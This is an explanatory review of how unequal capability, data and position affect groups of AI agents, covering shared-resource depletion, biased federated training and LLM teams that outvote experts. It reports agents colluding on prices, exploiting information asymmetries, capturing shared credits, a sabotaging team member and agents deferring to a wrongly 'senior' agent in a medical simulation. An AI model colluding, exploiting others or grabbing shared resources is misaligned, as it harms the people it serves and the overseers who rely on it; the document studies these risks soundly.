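# How unequal capabilities destabilise groups of AI agents: coordination failure, resource capture and dependence on one agent

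## What it means for agents to be unequal, and for their group to be unstable

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on text that plans what to do, with ordinary software that carries out the plan by running code, editing files or sending messages. The software returns the results to the model, which then picks the next step. Two or more agents form a group, or multi-agent system, when they can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents that read and write the same files are a group even if they never exchange messages.

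AI agents in a group often differ. One may run on faster hardware, another may have data the rest lack, and a third may hold rights over everyone's work. Some AI safety researchers expect such differences to make groups fail. Whether they are right depends on what "unequal" and "unstable" mean, and each word has several meanings.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reports that contributors to open-source projects already run several coding agents on the same body of code: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and agents from the open-source system OpenClaw. It also describes a team that draws on a fixed pool of API credits, which are used up by calls to outside services and refilled once a day. A project could combine the two, with three agents from three suppliers sharing one daily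 budget. It would not be obvious which agent was the strongest if the first ran on the best model, only the second could merge changes into the main version of the code, and only the third could read the customer database.

Organisations rarely built such teams on purpose in mid-2026, judging by what firms told Reid and colleagues. The main exception was coding products in which one agent launches several workers and divides the task among them. Much of the evidence about unequal groups therefore comes from simulations and benchmarks.

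### Four sources of inequality

Capability inequality is a difference in computing power, data access or skill that lets one agent do more than another. Computing power covers how fast an agent runs and its inference budget, which is the computation it may use while working on a problem. Data access is what the agent can read. Skill is how well it reasons and how much it knows, which for a language-model agent depends mostly on the underlying model. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides agents into strong and weak on this basis.

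The fourth source of inequality, positional power, comes from an agent's rights or its turn in the order of moves rather than from its capabilities. The agent that may merge code can block the other two however good their work is. An agent that starts at midnight, just after the credits refill, has an advantage over one that starts at nine. Giving the other agents better models would not remove either advantage. Even a uniform group, whose members all run the same model, can be unequal in this way. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, all the agents in a team share a model, but the experimenter can set each agent's role and tools separately.

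The four sources often go together, since whoever pays for the best model can usually pay for more computation too. But Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that the components of an agent's quality "need not move together". They write about inequality between the people and firms that use agents, but the point also applies to agents within one team. Cheaper computation may give everyone access to a clever model while a few platform owners still decide whose agents can connect to their databases.

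Within a team, the most capable agent can have fewer permissions or less information than the others. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent with permissions that is persuaded to act on behalf of an agent without them. The deputy may be the weaker model, such as a modest help-desk agent with administrator's rights. It is also common for a stronger model to direct the work but lack information that weaker agents have. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes systems in which a principal agent splits up a task, assigns the pieces and combines the answers, while each sub-agent works from its own local information. The principal may run on the strongest model in the group without having read any of the source documents.

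*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) helps separate the effects of three of the sources of inequality. It varied the size of the orchestrator (the agent that plans and delegates), the size of its sub-agents, and whether each had "thinking" switched on, meaning extra computation for reasoning before it acts. Here size stands in for skill, thinking for inference budget, and the orchestrator's role for position. With thinking on, an orchestrator of 8 billion parameters scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, when its sub-agents had 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A nearly twentyfold increase in sub-agent size therefore raised the score by only 0.6 points. Switching on thinking in the small orchestrator helped more than replacing it with a large one. These are low scores by small models on a single benchmark, and stronger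 teams may behave differently. Still, the same amount of computation can matter a great deal in one position and hardly at all in another, so a list of each agent's resources does not show which agents have influence. The dominant agent, the one whose choices affect the group's outcome far more than any other member's, need not be the most capable.

### Difference without rank

Inequality between agents implies a ranking, but diversity does not, since two specialists can differ without either being stronger. One way to define the ranking is to call agent A stronger than agent B, for a given group, if A does at least as well as B on every task the group has to do and better on at least one. The two are diverse if each does better than the other on some task. Many real pairs are diverse but lopsided, with one agent better at most tasks. If A is better at nine kinds of task and B at the tenth,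 measuring how unequal they are requires knowing how much the tenth matters.

The literature tends not to separate differences in specialism from differences in ability. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, divides teams into homogeneous and heterogeneous ones, and counts a team as heterogeneous if its agents have either different models or different specialisms. It concludes that heterogeneity consistently improves performance and robustness. That may well be true for specialists. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that three-agent teams using a single model as planner, executor and verifier clustered at 68–73% accuracy, and that the best team mixed three models. The paper credits the gain to specialisation across models rather than to the third agent. Such results are evidence for dividing labour, but they don't show what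 happens when one agent is simply better than the rest.

*AgentFugue* (2026) comes closer to that question. The experimenters started with one model and added three others in turn, all connected through a shared hub where agents leave notes for one another. Every model did better in the full team than alone, and the weakest gained the most, by double-digit margins. So inequality does not by itself make a group unstable. It matters, though, that the notes were not scarce. An agent could read them without using them up, and the stronger agents had no reason to keep the weaker ones away.

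Differences between agents can also harm a group when no agent is stronger than the others. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested identical agents with equal rights, showing them the same list of targets in different orders. When the agents had to divide the targets among themselves, the different orders helped at least one of the standard methods. When they had to agree on one target, each picked the first on its own list, and every standard method collapsed. Having each agent sort the list by the same rule before choosing fixed the problem. So if a group fails after one agent is given a better model, the experimenter must rule out that the failure came from the agents being different rather than from their unequal capability.

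### Shared goals, overlapping goals and the kinds of failure

A shared goal is the objective that the whole group is meant to serve. If the three coding agents are all told to get a working release out by Friday, they share a goal in the strict sense, which means that they rank every possible outcome in the same order. If each is instead told to close as many of its own supplier's tickets as possible, their goals overlap, because all three lose if the project collapses, but they aren't the same, because each does better when it has more credits and the others have fewer. Giving agents identically worded instructions doesn't guarantee a shared goal either, since two agents that are each told to win the same prize are rivals.

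Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, build their classification of failures on this distinction. The work is the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. It names three failure modes:

- Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal.
- Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ in part. The term covers any outcome that the agents could have improved for one of them without making another worse off, so it takes in the ruin of a shared resource as well as open fighting.
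- Collusion is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues' example of miscoordination involves no inequality between the agents. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, and the specialised pair failed in 31. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to lessen as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because those problems come from what the agents pursue.

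Hammond and colleagues discuss asymmetries between agents in two places. Alongside the failure modes, they list seven risk factors, conditions that make failure more likely, and one of these is unequal information. In the standard illustration, the seller of a used car knows its condition but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so a sale that would suit both may fall through. More intelligence does not obviously solve this, since the obstacle is the seller's incentive rather than a lack of ability. Unequal capability is not one of the seven factors. It appears later, in a discussion of ethics, where Hammond and colleagues suggest that stronger or more numerous agents might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, and that money will buy performance more directly as models come to rely on computation at the time of use. They present these as possibilities and report no experiments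 of their own on them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work in February 2025, most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed "information and capability asymmetries" as a single risk factor, because a stronger agent is better placed to spot a flaw in its counterpart and build a strategy around it.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes having an advantage from exploiting it. Let π be the joint behaviour of the agents when one of them acts on private information, and π′ their joint behaviour when it has no such advantage. That agent exploits the asymmetry if its own payoff is higher under π than under π′ while the other agents, or the group as a whole, do worse. An agent that uses its extra knowledge to everyone's benefit is therefore not exploiting the asymmetry.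 The paper's test case is a supplier's agent that knows the most a purchaser will pay and raises its price accordingly.

### The commons problem

The pool of credits is a common-pool resource, which is a limited stock that many can draw on and where what one takes is lost to the others. An extra credit helps the agent that spends it, but all three share the resulting shortage. An agent that holds back gains nothing, because the others can spend what it saved. Each agent therefore has reason to draw freely, and the pool runs out before the end of the day, which stops even the agents that spent sparingly. Garrett Hardin described this problem, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. With fish or pasture, overuse can do more lasting damage because the stock may not grow back.

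Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can avoid the tragedy of the commons through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Reid and colleagues argue that agents built on language models are especially prone to it, because an agent may overlook conservation entirely unless its instructions mention it. They also doubt that voluntary restraint can work, since agents that do not hold back soon extract more than one that does.

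This reasoning doesn't depend on inequality, since three identical agents can empty the pool. Inequality adds a second possible outcome, in which the resource survives but only a few control it. Hammond and colleagues write that ungoverned agents may deplete shared resources or put them out of reach of all but "a small number of powerful actors". Researchers have since simulated commons in which one agent has more power than the others, partly to find out which outcome follows.

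### Four things that "unstable" can mean

In the mathematics of changing systems, instability refers to feedback loops, endless cycles and sudden shifts, which is roughly what Hammond and colleagues mean by "destabilising dynamics". By that definition, a group in which one agent takes every credit every day is stable. People who say that inequality destabilises a group usually mean one of four other effects.

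Displacement of the shared goal occurs when the group's work comes to serve the dominant agent's own objective instead of the group's original one. The three agents may still work together smoothly, but on the first supplier's tickets rather than the release. Coordination failure is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible, as when two of them rewrite the same file in ways that do not fit together. This is slightly broader than what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, because it includes agents whose goals are compatible but not identical. Resource capture means that one or a few agents take most of a shared resource and leave the others short. Fragility is the tendency of the whole system to fail when one part fails, as when the only agent with merge rights goes offline and no work reaches the main version.

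Anyone who calls a group unstable has to say which kind of instability they mean, because fixing one kind can cause another. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can solve a coordination problem simply by having one announce what it will do and the rest follow. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. But if the group relies on this method and the leader fails, the others have no one to follow. The method prevents coordination failure but makes the group more fragile, and an experiment that measured only coordination failure would record an improvement.

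### A hard case: the coordinator that takes most of the compute

Suppose the pool provides 1,000 credits a day. A strong coordinator, which divides up the work and checks the results, uses 700 of them, and three weaker workers use 100 each. The coordinator also does most of the useful work.

The coordinator's share alone does not amount to capture, because the definition also requires that the other agents have less than they need. If the workers' tasks need only 100 credits each, the workers have enough and there is no capture. If the tasks need 150 each, the workers are 150 credits short between them and the coordinator has captured the pool. Whether that leaves the group worse off depends on whether the workers would have achieved more with those 150 credits than the coordinator did. In the orchestrator experiment on GAIA, the planner's reasoning raised the score most and added 8 per cent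 to the running time, while reasoning by the sub-agents added 77 per cent. A manager with those figures would be right to give the coordinator the larger budget.

However, the coordinator hands out the tasks, so the claim that it does most of the useful work may not justify its share of the credits. If it keeps the valuable tasks for itself, its output will look impressive whatever its skill. Comparing its output with that of a worker given the same tasks and budget for a while would show how much is due to skill.

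Displacement depends on what the coordinator uses the credits for. A coordinator that puts its own supplier's tickets first has displaced the shared goal even if it uses only 300 credits, whereas spending 700 on the release does not displace it. The group probably coordinates well, since everyone works from one plan, but it looks worst on fragility. If the coordinator is unavailable for a day and the workers cannot divide up the tasks without it, the group loses nearly all its output, however well the coordinator had spent its credits.

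## How unequal computing power and data pull joint training away from the shared goal

In joint training, where several computers train one model together, the goal can shift without any computer choosing to change it, unlike when a coordinator chooses to put its own supplier's tickets first. Each computer is an agent only in a limited sense, because it runs a learning program that adjusts the model to fit its own data and makes no plans about the others. But if one computer is faster or holds more data, the finished model may suit that computer's data better than the group intended.

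### Federated averaging

Federated learning is a way to train one model on data that never leave the computers holding them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to collect. A central server runs the training in rounds, and the phones (the participants) do most of the computing:

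1. The server picks some of the participants and sends each a copy of the current model.
2. Each participant improves its copy by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own data, measures the model's error (the loss), changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats this with the next batch.
3. Each participant sends its changed copy back.
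4. The server averages the copies, parameter by parameter, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round.

McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging. It works partly because every copy in a round starts from the same model. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random settings, the result performed poorly, but when both models had started from the same settings, the average performed better than either one. They let participants take many training steps per round because phones have fast processors and slow connections. Doing so cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronising after every step.

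The shared goal in this setting is an explicit formula. Write x for the model's parameters, F_i(x) for participant i's loss on its own data, and p_i for the weight that the group intends participant i to have, with the weights adding up to one. The group wants the x that minimises

F(x) = Σ p_i F_i(x).

If every participant took one step per round, averaging the copies would be equivalent to taking one step on the shared goal F, but when participants take different numbers of steps, training optimises a different goal.

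### How extra steps become extra weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what that other goal is. Suppose participant i takes t_i steps of size η in each round, and η is so small that the slope of its loss, ∇F_i(x), hardly changes along the way. Its copy then moves by about −η t_i ∇F_i(x). The server multiplies each movement by p_i and adds them up, so the shared model moves by about

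−η Σ p_i t_i ∇F_i(x).

Training settles where this sum is zero. For simple bowl-shaped losses, that point minimises Σ p_i t_i F_i(x), which weights participant i by p_i t_i instead of p_i. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch objective inconsistency.

For example, two participants with equal intended weights train a model with a single parameter, x. Participant A's loss is ½x², which is lowest at 0, and B's is ½(x − 10)², which is lowest at 10, so the shared optimum is 5. If A's hardware completes one step per round and B's completes four, B has four times A's effective weight, and training settles near 8.

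| Participant | Best value | Steps per round | Intended weight | Effective weight | Loss at 5 | Loss at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 12.5 | 32 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 12.5 | 2 |

The average loss rises from 12.5 to 17, and A bears all of the cost.

The figure of 8 holds only in the limit of very small steps. With η = 0.1, each step takes a participant's copy a tenth of the way to its own best value. In one round, A's single step covers 0.1 of that distance, and B's four steps cover 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439 of it. The two movements cancel when 0.1x = 0.3439(10 − x), so x is about 7.75. Larger steps weaken the shift, because B's later steps get shorter as its copy nears 10.

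Training for more rounds does not remove the error. For a much wider class of losses, including those of neural networks, Wang and colleagues prove that the squared slope of the shared loss, which would be zero at an optimum, can stop falling at a level on the order of χ²κ². Here χ² = Σ (p_i − w_i)²/w_i measures how far the effective weights w_i are from the intended weights p_i, and κ² measures how much the participants' slopes differ. In the example, χ² is 0.5625 and the spread of the slopes under the effective weights is 16. Their product is 9, which equals the square of the shared loss's slope at 8.

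By the same formula, the final result does not shift if either χ² or κ² is zero. χ² is zero when all participants take the same number of steps with the same method. κ² is zero when their losses are identical, and a fast participant can then take a hundred steps for each one its neighbour takes, because both are minimising the same loss. Unequal computing power therefore pulls training away from the shared goal only when the participants' data also favour different solutions.

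B runs the same program as A and has no information about A's best value, so it pulls the result away from the shared goal without intending to. Giving B better instructions would achieve nothing. The server's averaging rule gives faster agents more influence, so the remedy is to change that rule.

### Dividing out the steps

Wang and colleagues' correction, FedNova, divides each participant's movement by its number of steps before averaging. The server then multiplies the result by the average number of steps, 2.5 in the example, so that training doesn't slow down. The effective weights return to one half each, and with very small steps the model settles at 5. With η = 0.1 it settles at about 4.6, slightly closer to A, because B's four steps shrink as they go and are on average shorter than A's single step.

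Other remedies slow training. The server can make every machine take the same number of steps, but this leaves fast machines idle while slow ones finish. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) proposed a penalty that pulls each copy back towards the model it started the round with. Wang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty brings the weights closer to the intended ones but slows learning. The penalty removes the mismatch completely only when it is so strong that a whole round achieves about as much as one step.

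They tested the correction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They divided the photographs very unevenly among 16 participants, trained a neural network for 100 rounds, and measured its accuracy on the undivided test set. Each participant made either two passes over its own data per round or a random number from two to five. Some runs added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, or variance reduction, which corrects each participant's direction using the group's.

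| Local training | Passes per round | Steps per round | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, steps divided out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 2 | 16–408 | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| With momentum | 2 | 16–408 | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 2 to 5 | 16–1,020 | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| With momentum | 2 to 5 | 16–1,020 | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| With variance reduction | 2 to 5 | 16–1,020 | 74.7% | 74.7% |

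The gains of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points are well outside the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy after 100 rounds depends on both the solution training is converging to and the speed of convergence. The corrected method was also faster, so not all of the improvement comes from converging to a better solution. The last row shows that variance reduction, which doubles the communication, left nothing for the new weights to improve.

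### Data that count twice

In the runs with two passes, participants took different numbers of steps because they held different amounts of data, not because their hardware differed in speed. The formula treats the two causes alike, but the amount of data also affects the shared goal directly. McMahan and colleagues set each participant's intended weight to its share of all the examples, so that every example counts equally. If A holds 100 examples and B holds 400, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the shared optimum is 8. One may object that this gives participants with more data too much influence, but that is an objection to the choice of goal, since training that reaches 8 has not been pulled away from it.

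If everyone makes the same number of passes over their data, a participant with four times the data takes four times as many steps. B's data then count twice, once in the weights and again in the steps. The effective weights become 1/17 and 16/17, and with small steps training settles at about 9.4. The agreed weights already put the target at 8, so only the move from 8 to 9.4 is unintended. Anyone checking a joint model for displacement therefore has to compare it with the result the agreed weights would give, and those weights may be far from equal.

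### Participants that the server leaves out

Servers often set a deadline and average only the copies that arrive in time. If A always misses the deadline, its copy is never included and the model goes to 10. Dropping slow participants can also reverse the bias towards participants with more data. If A and B have equally fast processors, B needs four times as long to pass over its 400 examples. A server that keeps only the first copy to arrive would then always keep A's, and the model would go to 0. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, warns that keeping the quickest results may over-represent both newer phones, whose owners tend to be better off, and phones with little data.

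Accepting unfinished work is usually better than discarding it. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* simulated groups in which 0, 50 or 90 per cent of devices failed to complete their 20 passes in time. Standard federated averaging dropped those devices, but including their partial work made training faster and more stable. However, the included updates then reflect different numbers of steps, which is a new reason to divide each update by its step count.

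The imbalance can be large in practice. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) simulated training with data from real phones and found that the busiest 30 per cent of devices did 81 per cent of the computation, compared with 54 per cent in a simulation that ignored differences between devices. Up to 30 per cent of devices had never taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy. Phones were left out more often because they were in the wrong state to join than because their hardware was slow. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system, which trains only on phones that are charging and on an unmetered network.

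As a safeguard, Google tested each finished model on live users and compared several measures of quality before adopting it. This should catch a model that is worse overall, but it could miss harm to a small group whose phones rarely qualify for training, unless someone examines that group separately. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) focuses on the case where slow devices hold kinds of data that no fast device has. The server then cannot make up for the missing phones by training longer on the others.

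### Servers that don't wait

Many newer systems avoid both deadlines and idle machines by working asynchronously, which means the server updates the model whenever any participant reports. Fast participants then contribute more updates instead of more steps per update, so the model is still biased towards them. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits the error in each server update into sampling noise, the delay since a participant last saw the model, and the bias from including only some participants. The bias comes from a design choice, and the paper's method targets it by having the server store the latest contribution from every participant and average all of them each time a new one arrives. A slow participant's contribution may be old, but it still gets full weight. In the paper's experiments, this method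 converged faster and reached higher accuracy than methods that average only recent arrivals, especially when data and delays differed greatly between participants.

*Rescaled Asynchronous SGD* (2026) shows that a more obvious fix, giving old updates less weight because slow participants computed them from an outdated model, can backfire. In its example, the fast worker needs 1 unit of time per update and the slow one needs 100. The best value is 1 for the fast worker and −1 for the slow one, so the fair optimum is 0. Discounting by delay barely reduces the fast worker's updates but shrinks the slow worker's, so the model settles close to 1. The paper's method rescales in the opposite direction, and the model ends near 0.

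The bias again depends on how much the participants' data differ. *CoASFL* (2026) studied a variant of joint training in which the participants and the server each hold part of the model. It measured how far the mix of labels reaching the server departed from the mix under balanced participation. For the same imbalance in participation, this gap was nearly twice as large when the participants' data differed as when their data were alike.

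### Language models on unequal hardware

Training a language model takes so much computation that a weak machine may contribute little or nothing. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that participants with few resources often cannot help fine-tune a large model in time, which may bias the result towards those that can.

Fine-tuning can also waste what the stronger participants add. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the model, and better-equipped participants can use a higher rank. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, found that in one leading method the extra directions fade. If only one of three participants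 has a given direction, the server still divides by three, so the direction shrinks to a third of its size after one round and, unless further training rebuilds it, to a ninth after two. The strong participant then has too little influence. The fix is for the server to average each direction only over the participants that have it, which, like FedNova's fix, matches the average to what each participant actually did.

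Several recent experiments show that training from scratch can tolerate unequal hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model at Google on eight groups of chips of two types. The slowest group was about 18 per cent slower than the fastest, before they added further random variation. When every merge waited for all eight groups, the model averaged 54.4 on text tasks and 37.6 on image tasks, but the chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. Merging as soon as any one group was ready raised that to 100 per cent but cut the scores to 51.4 and 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups kept the chips fully busy and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

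Their system deliberately gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. This need not pull training away from the shared goal, because the groups work through separate portions of one training mixture, and a faster group mostly adds more training on that same mixture. The drop in scores without the grace period is therefore weak evidence that the goal shifted, and more likely came from merging one group's work at a time.

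Other designs change how the weak machines take part. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), well-equipped participants each run a copy of the model, while several poorly equipped ones share one copy, each handling a slice. The loss of quality was minimal across several model sizes. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) has a machine with a slow connection train for fewer steps before each exchange, in some runs 15 or just one against the others' 30. If the slow machine held the only data of some kind, having it train less would carry the risk that Wang and colleagues identified.

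In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) tested joint training with unequal hardware and different data. Five workers trained a small language model together, each on a different language, taking between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest worker, which trained on English, supplied 58.2 per cent of all updates, while the two slowest together supplied 12 per cent. Having slow workers take fewer steps before sending each update brought every worker's share to between 19 and 22 per cent, but did not consistently lower the loss, which *HeLoCo* attributes to the lost local training. The workers' contributions were also less equal than these shares suggest, because a slow worker's update now contained fewer steps and so probably changed the model less.

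In further runs, still with different data on each worker, they compared their method, which applies each update as it arrives, with waiting for all five workers. With five equally fast workers, their method reached a loss of 6.50. With one fast worker and four that were fifteen times slower, it reached a worse loss of 7.64 on the same amount of text, while waiting for all five gave 6.62. Given equal running time, the two approaches performed nearly the same in that group, because waiting for the slow workers takes so long. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from outdated updates and how much from getting most updates from one worker.

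Al Asif and colleagues' method compares each late update with the model's recent direction and weakens the parts that point the other way. When one worker supplies most of the updates, that worker largely sets the direction, so the method could in principle suppress what is distinctive about the slower workers' languages. This did not happen in their test. The loss was lower than with a rival method by 0.13 for German and 0.24 for French, both on slower workers, and by only 0.02 for English. However, the model had just 15 million parameters, and the main problem for the slowest workers was that they sent so few updates, which no adjustment of those updates could fix.

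## Coordination failure in teams whose members differ in ability

Agents that make plans can also fail to reach a shared goal because they get in one another's way. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classified the ways several AI systems can fail together, including coordination failure. In his toy model of coordination failure, agents with limited money bid for a fixed amount of a resource, such as computing time. Each agent receives a share proportional to its bid and spends its remaining money on using that share. All the agents care about the group's total output, but only money spent on using the resource adds to that total, because bidding just moves the resource from one agent to another.

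Manheim does not specify the production formula. Suppose an agent's output is its skill times its share of the resource times its remaining money. Suppose also that agent A has skill 3, agent B has skill 1, and each starts with 10 units of money.

| A's bid | B's bid | A's output | B's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

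The total drops from 27 to 18 because B is less skilled than A. If they were equally skilled, the second row would also total 27. The further drop to 10 comes from the bidding contest, which would also hurt equally skilled agents. Manheim argues that a less capable agent can harm its own goals by taking a resource and then using it badly, as B does in the second row.

But B wants the total to be high, so it would not bid if it knew both skills. If it wrongly estimated its own skill at 4, it would expect a bid of 1 to raise the total to 31.5. The loss in this example therefore requires both a difference in skill and a mistake about it. The model cannot show whether real teams fail for the same reason or would fail even if every member knew who was best. Experimenters can test this by telling all the members who is best.

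### Experts outvoted by their teams

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four language-model agents in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They cite studies finding that human teams usually perform at the level of their expert once they know who it is. In their experiment, each agent first answered alone. The team then held four rounds of open discussion, with a random speaking order and no assigned roles. Afterwards, every agent answered again, and the majority answer became the team's.

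Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. One agent received all the expert information and the others received none. Teams used one of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, or a mix of both. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place.

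| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, not named | One expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Teams of four equally informed agents did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself was not the problem. Naming the expert made almost no difference on the survival tasks, even though the other agents were told to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. The teams still lost most of what their expert could have contributed, and not knowing who the expert was cannot explain that loss. The results for four-expert teams rest on only three runs for each of three line-ups, but the gaps on the survival tasks are large compared with the variation between runs.

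These errors are measured against the performance of a team's expert working alone. The teams still did at least as well as the average of their members, so an expert who joins three uninformed agents probably helps them, though the group could do better still by listening to the expert.

Pappu and colleagues searched the transcripts for why teams did worse than their expert. They had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, mark the turns in which a non-expert deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 94 per cent of its labels. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. A non-expert called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and president tasks, teams whose non-experts proposed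 more compromises fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams with more deference stayed closer. Teams also did worse when the expert gave way. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to count as evidence.

The shortfall grew as teams went from two to four to eight members, which is consistent with each added member pulling the result further from the expert's view. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they did not compare them with versions that lack this training.

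They also ran teams of mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests, which produced their headline shortfall of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. The baseline is the share of questions that at least one member could answer alone, rather than the best member's score, so a team reaches it only by picking the right member every time. The percentages come from runs in which nobody named an expert, although the paper's conclusion applies them to teams that knew who their expert was.

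| Test | Best member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

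When the team knew which member was the expert on each question, the shortfall shrank to between 3.7 and 24.2 per cent, and the team beat its best single member on four of the five tests. Without a named expert, it scored within two points of its best member on four tests, a difference too small to be conclusive with 100 questions. It clearly fell short only on MATH-500, where it finished 10.5 points behind its best member and two of the four members scored below 40 per cent on their own.

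Naming the expert closed more than half of the gap on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, so poor information accounts for much of the loss on these tests. But no working team could have had that information, because the experimenters used the answer key to choose an expert for each question. The instruction for SimpleQA also described the expert's answer as known to be correct.

Naming the expert helped here but not on the survival rankings, possibly because a list of 15 items leaves plenty of room to compromise, while two different answers to a factual question usually have nothing halfway between them. The president task, with only four places to fill, fell in between.

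As a remedy, Pappu and colleagues had an automatic optimiser rewrite the instruction that names the expert. For the Moon task, the new instruction told the agents to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. If the team followed the instruction perfectly, the other three agents would only repeat the expert's answer, so anyone who can name the expert in advance may as well ask the expert alone. Pappu and colleagues also tried other discussion formats without naming an expert. When agents could abstain, the MATH-500 score rose from 63 to 71 per cent, but a debate format without that option reached 70. Both formats scored slightly lower than ordinary discussion on SimpleQA.

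Compromise may also protect a team. In further runs on the survival tasks, one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the result, and nobody had expert information. Teams of every size produced rankings that were only slightly worse. The averaging that weakens an expert's influence would also weaken a saboteur's, but these runs did not test that explanation directly, and there were only three per condition. If it is right, telling a team to copy a named expert removes this protection and leaves the team exposed if the wrong member is named.

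### Deference to the wrong member

One simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* shows what can happen when the name is wrong. The paper examines 15 risks, from price-fixing to duplicated work, using the same general design. The experimenters fix the task, the agents' roles and the outcome that counts as failure, then repeat the simulation while changing one feature of how the agents interact. An outside measure, rather than the agents' own account, determines whether a run failed. The simulations described here have a small number of runs, at most ten per condition.

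The simulation of deference has five agents prepare a treatment plan for a patient, each passing its work to the next:

1. The first adds objective risk scores to the record.
2. The second applies clinical guidelines and recommends plan A, which is correct.
3. The third plays a senior clinician who distrusts "paper data" and recommends plan B, which is wrong.
4. The fourth checks for allergies, dangerous drug combinations and dosing errors.
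5. The fifth writes the final plan.

In one condition, the last two agents read that the clinician was highly experienced, along with a warning that authorities can be wrong. In the other, they read neither statement. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs of the first condition and in none of the ten runs of the second.

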